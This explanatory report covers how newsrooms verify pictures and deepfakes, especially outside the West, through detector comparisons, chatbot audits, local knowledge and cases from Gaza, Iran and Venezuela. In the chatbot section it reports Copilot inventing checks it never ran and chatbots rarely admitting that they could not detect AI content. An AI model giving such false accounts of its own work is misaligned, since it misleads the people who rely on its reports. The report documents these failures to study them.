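*TRIED* is presented as a benchmark but doesn't produce an accuracy score. Its aims can also conflict. A detailed explanation of how a detector works may help forgers evade it, and larger collections of faces may be useful for surveillance. A detector could also meet all six elements without having any local knowledge. The fairness element covers whether it works as well on Ghanaian faces as on European ones, not whether it knows what Ghanaian police wear.

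### How accurate are the public tools?

A deepfake of Barack Obama fooled a public detector in February 2024 after testers lowered the video's resolution and cut off the end, according to the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* (2024). The cropped picture of the Pentagon explosion also fooled a detector, but both results are now out of date.

*How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison, in which two investigators with law-enforcement experience tested six free tools. Three display patterns of noise and compression, which the investigator has to interpret. The other three are AI classifiers that give a verdict and a score. Before seeing the classifiers' results, one investigator also judged the same images by eye, using only zoom.

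| Tool or person | Images | Fakes caught (%) | Real images accepted (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | 100 | 83 | 70 | 78 |
| FotoForensics | 100 | 84 | 57 | 74 |
| InVID & WeVerify | 100 | 87 | 38 | 69 |
| FaceOnLive | 150 | 70 | 92 | 79 |
| Bitmind | 150 | 52 | 92 | 68 |
| DecopyAI | 150 | 48 | 93 | 66 |
| Investigator | 150 | 94 | 93 | 94 |

The investigators wrongly flagged 62% of the real images when they used InVID's forensic filters. Some of these filters react to ordinary compression, resizing or strong colours. In the earlier odds calculation, a flag from InVID would multiply the odds of fabrication by about 1.4, and one from FaceOnLive by about 8. The result applies only to InVID's filters, not to its other functions, such as the frame extraction that helped Africa Check trace the Tanzanian police video.

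All three classifiers missed all ten fakes made with HeyGen, a commercial avatar generator. Because tools can all be wrong about the same fake, their agreement can't replace independent evidence.

Agreement between a person and a tool was more useful. When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time. When they disagreed, the investigator was right 83% to 89% of the time.

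However, the 94% in the table is one experienced person's score, and most of the 150 images were faces from research collections or older generators. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found that people did only slightly better than chance on 200 real and 1,200 generated images of legal evidence. Four multimodal models were excellent at recognizing real images but repeatedly missed sophisticated fakes. Whether a fake could be spotted depended largely on which generator made it.

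Better detectors may exist, but a small newsroom may not have them. In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Microsoft speculates that proprietary detectors could be about 95% accurate on content from known generators if nobody has tried to fool them, and notes that off-the-shelf detectors do significantly worse. Neither that estimate nor the six-tool comparison is broken down by region, so we can't tell from them whether a newsroom in Lagos would get worse results than one in London, or by how much.

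### Chatbots asked to verify news pictures

Many people ask chatbots whether a picture is real. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports an audit in which researchers gave seven models ten genuine photographs from news events. They asked whether each photograph was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of 280 queries (5%) produced the right place, date and photographer. The best model, GPT-5, did so just over a quarter of the time.

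Every model labelled at least one of the real photographs as AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza partly because it found no copy in reputable news outlets, although they had published it.

The audit also suggests that these searches fail because most of the chatbots turned the picture into a description and searched for the words, whereas reverse image search compares the picture itself with other pictures. One model placed a kitchen damaged by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco in wartime Ukraine, because the description "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fit photographs from both places. Given a picture of the Myanmar earthquake, Copilot invented a list of checks it had supposedly run and concluded that someone named John Smith had taken the picture in Moscow.

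Chatbots also make the opposite error, failing to identify fakes. For *AI Fools Itself* (2026), Chomnalez and Marchl made 20 videos of false claims with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and removed the watermarks. They asked three chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video. Grok failed on 38 of the 40 prompts, ChatGPT on 37 and Gemini on 31, counting refusals as failures. The chatbots rarely disclosed that they couldn't detect AI-generated content. The test included no real videos, so a chatbot that called everything fake would have had a perfect score.

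A trial by Full Fact used claims that its staff were checking anyway. From February 2026, reporters put a neutral question about each claim to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing their own article. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. The errors about places outside the West went in several directions:

- Grok placed a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia in Tel Aviv.
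- Grok described a traffic jam in Armenia as people leaving Crimea, while Gemini 2.5 Pro placed it at a festival in Nevada.
- ChatGPT took a scene from an Egyptian television series for real footage of an Israeli soldier.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and repeated the mistake after Full Fact had published its article.

We can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors without the total number of questions. OpenAI also objected to the method, pointing out that Full Fact had used its developer interface and sent links to posts instead of the files themselves. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims when staff retested them. But by then some of the chatbots could find Full Fact's articles, and several cited them when correcting themselves. Access to published fact-checks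 helps people who ask later more than it helps the first newsroom to check a clip.

None of these audits reports separate error rates for Western and non-Western events, and newer models have since been released. But the audits show that chatbots have made both kinds of error on news pictures and can give convincing details of checks they never ran. Columbia Journalism Review still sees a use for chatbots, which may read a blurred sign or recognise a building style that the checker missed. The checker can then verify that clue separately.

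### Do local people do better?

Local people seem well placed to supply missing local knowledge, but the closest direct test of this used text. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela, 2025), 56 South Africans and 33 people from elsewhere read ten true articles about South Africa and ten false versions written by GPT-4o. They rated each from 1 ("definitely fake") to 5 ("definitely true").

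South Africans were closer than the others to an ideal reader on true articles (off by 40% of the maximum, compared with 52%) but further away on false articles (62%, compared with 55%). Over all 20 articles, the two groups were off by almost the same amount.

Converting these errors back to the original scale shows that South Africans gave the true articles an average rating of 3.41 and the false ones 3.49, while the others gave them 2.92 and 3.19. Both groups found the false articles slightly more believable, and South Africans trusted both kinds more. South Africans also said they relied on personal knowledge more often than the others did, but as often in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

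This is weak evidence about pictures. GPT-4o had inserted false claims into real stories, for example that a police commissioner had been passed over for a national post. Someone can know South Africa well and still be unable to tell that this is untrue, but a police officer who sees the wrong patch in a picture may recognise it at once. The sample was also small and young, with 61 of the 89 readers aged 18 to 24, and all the articles were in English.

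Local knowledge can help people check an image, as a case from Iran shows. After a strike on a school in the southern town of Minab in February 2026, some accounts blamed a failed Iranian missile and posted a picture of the supposed launch. According to New Lines Magazine, the picture came from Zanjan, about 800 miles away, and showed snow-capped mountains, which are not visible from Minab. Spotting that kind of clue requires knowing what is physically possible in a place, whereas judging the South African articles required knowing about a particular event.

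### What could help?

One remedy is to give the model reference material. Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues (2025), in *CAIRe*, built a system that rates how relevant an image is to each culture on a list, from 1 to 5. It first finds the 20 most similar entries in a collection of six million, then chooses the one whose name best fits the picture:

e* = arg max sim(E(I), E(name of e)), for e among the 20 entries,

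where E turns a picture or a name into a list of numbers and sim measures how alike two lists are. A language model then reads the Wikipedia article on that entry and gives the ratings.

On 68 rare cultural items, retrieval raised the F1 score of Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 41.0 to 65.5. A related model that was given the retrieved article but not the picture scored 68.9. Retrieval found exactly the right article for 86% of the items, and the text was then enough without the picture.

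This works well for identifying things but causes a problem when checking them. If someone alters a Philippine police patch, the most similar entry may well be the genuine patch, and a model that reads only the article cannot notice the change. The system also rates relevance rather than correctness. Portuguese-style tiles are relevant to Brazil and Morocco as well as Portugal, but a checker can't use that to determine whether a particular tiled wall belongs in Rabat.

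The benefit also varied by country. On everyday subjects such as weddings and breakfast, Qwen2.5-VL's ratings of real photographs came closer to those of local people, with agreement rising from 0.61 to 0.66 on average, but for Nigeria agreement fell from 0.62 to 0.61. For generated pictures of Nigeria, it fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Yayavaram and colleagues think that uneven training data and thin coverage in the reference collection may explain the weaker results for Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico, so a general collection may be least helpful to checkers in the places where they need help most.

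A desk's own archive could fill some of these gaps. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that leading models judged claims poorly even with reasoning and web search, and that high-quality, selected evidence was key to better results. For pictures, such evidence could include dated photographs of uniforms, buses and official signs from the region.

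Local test sets would show which tools are worth using. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) has a method that a regional verification desk could copy. Each of its 600 AI images and 638 real photographs comes with evidence, such as the original photograph or a published investigation. Human reviewers confirm every label and keep fabricated pictures separate from real ones with false captions. A set built this way would leave out cases that nobody has solved, so tools would probably score better on it than in daily work.

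Local reviewers can explain what a tool has flagged, but one local expert per country isn't enough, since someone from Manila may not know what militias in Mindanao wear. Reviewers also need time and protection. When a human-rights group sent the Rapid Response Force extremely graphic footage, some experts chose not to watch it and relied on the tools. Images from regional sources can also be fake. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, describe how AI-generated pictures of Iran, several from the agency SalamPix, got past international newsrooms, including their own at DW.

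Desks can also report uncertainty instead of forcing a verdict. In the six-tool comparison, accepting a verdict only when the investigator and FaceOnLive agreed would have settled 77% of the images, with about 3% of those wrong, and left the rest open. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends recording what remains uncertain and contacting local witnesses as well as searching for the image.

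Some newer AI systems follow similar rules when they search. *EviScene* (2026) instructs an AI agent to note after each step what it has established and what it has yet to establish, and to search for facts about the event, place and date instead of asking whether the picture is fake. It also forbids the agent from using the surrounding scene to guess text it has not read. These rules address errors that models often make with signs and captions, but an agent can find local facts only if someone has put them online.

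### When people dismiss genuine evidence as AI

Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online to feed his family when Bluesky users accused him of being an AI creation because the embroidered English on his blanket was garbled. He spent hours arguing that he was a real person. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, point out that misspelt English is common on mass-produced textiles in markets where it serves as decoration. Someone who knew those markets would have recognised the blanket as ordinary.

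Here people raised the false alarm, but a model that treats bad spelling as a sign of AI would make the same mistake. The accusation is also hard to disprove, because a detector can point to a manipulated region but not to one that proves the picture is untouched.

After the strike on the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Iranian authorities said that around 170 people had died, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Some opposition accounts abroad called the photograph AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic. Full Fact found that an AI-generated picture of the burials was also circulating. In Full Fact's chatbot trial, Grok and a Gemini model misidentified a fake image of an Iranian children's funeral as real. When fake and genuine pictures of the same event circulate together, exposing the fake can make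 people doubt the genuine one, so a fact-check needs to make clear that the event happened.

Officials can use a chatbot's false alarm as evidence. In September 2025, Donald Trump shared a video of a US strike on a boat in the Caribbean. Venezuela's communications minister dismissed it by quoting a Gemini response that the video was most likely AI-generated, according to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian. A Grok response also suggested that it was AI-made, Gizmodo reported. Reuters found no sign of tampering in initial checks with a manipulation detector, according to an account on Airwars. The strongest evidence came from local reporting. Journalists from the Venezuelan outlet El Pitazo went to San Juan de Unare, where relatives and neighbours confirmed that 11 men had died, the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reported.

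People in power can also dismiss real footage as fake without using any tool. When a video showed a Ghanaian vice-presidential candidate making controversial promises, he called it a deepfake. The Rapid Response Force concluded that it was real, and anlen notes that there were several camera angles, a large crowd and a sign-language interpreter. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that liars gain when the public doubts real evidence.

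One error is therefore more harmful than the other in such cases. If a desk considers dismissing genuine evidence of a killing nine times as harmful as letting a fake through, it should call a clip fabricated only if it is more than 90% likely to be fake. Below that, it can say what it has checked and keep looking.

The evidence that most needs protection will often lack local details. During the crackdown on protesters in Iran in January 2026, people sent WITNESS photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz. Alimardani and Rigot explain that each frame showed only the ground, because people risked being seen if they raised the phone higher. The pictures included no sign, uniform or building for a model or a local expert to check. For pictures like these, Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let witnesses record identifying data with the file and control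 who sees it.
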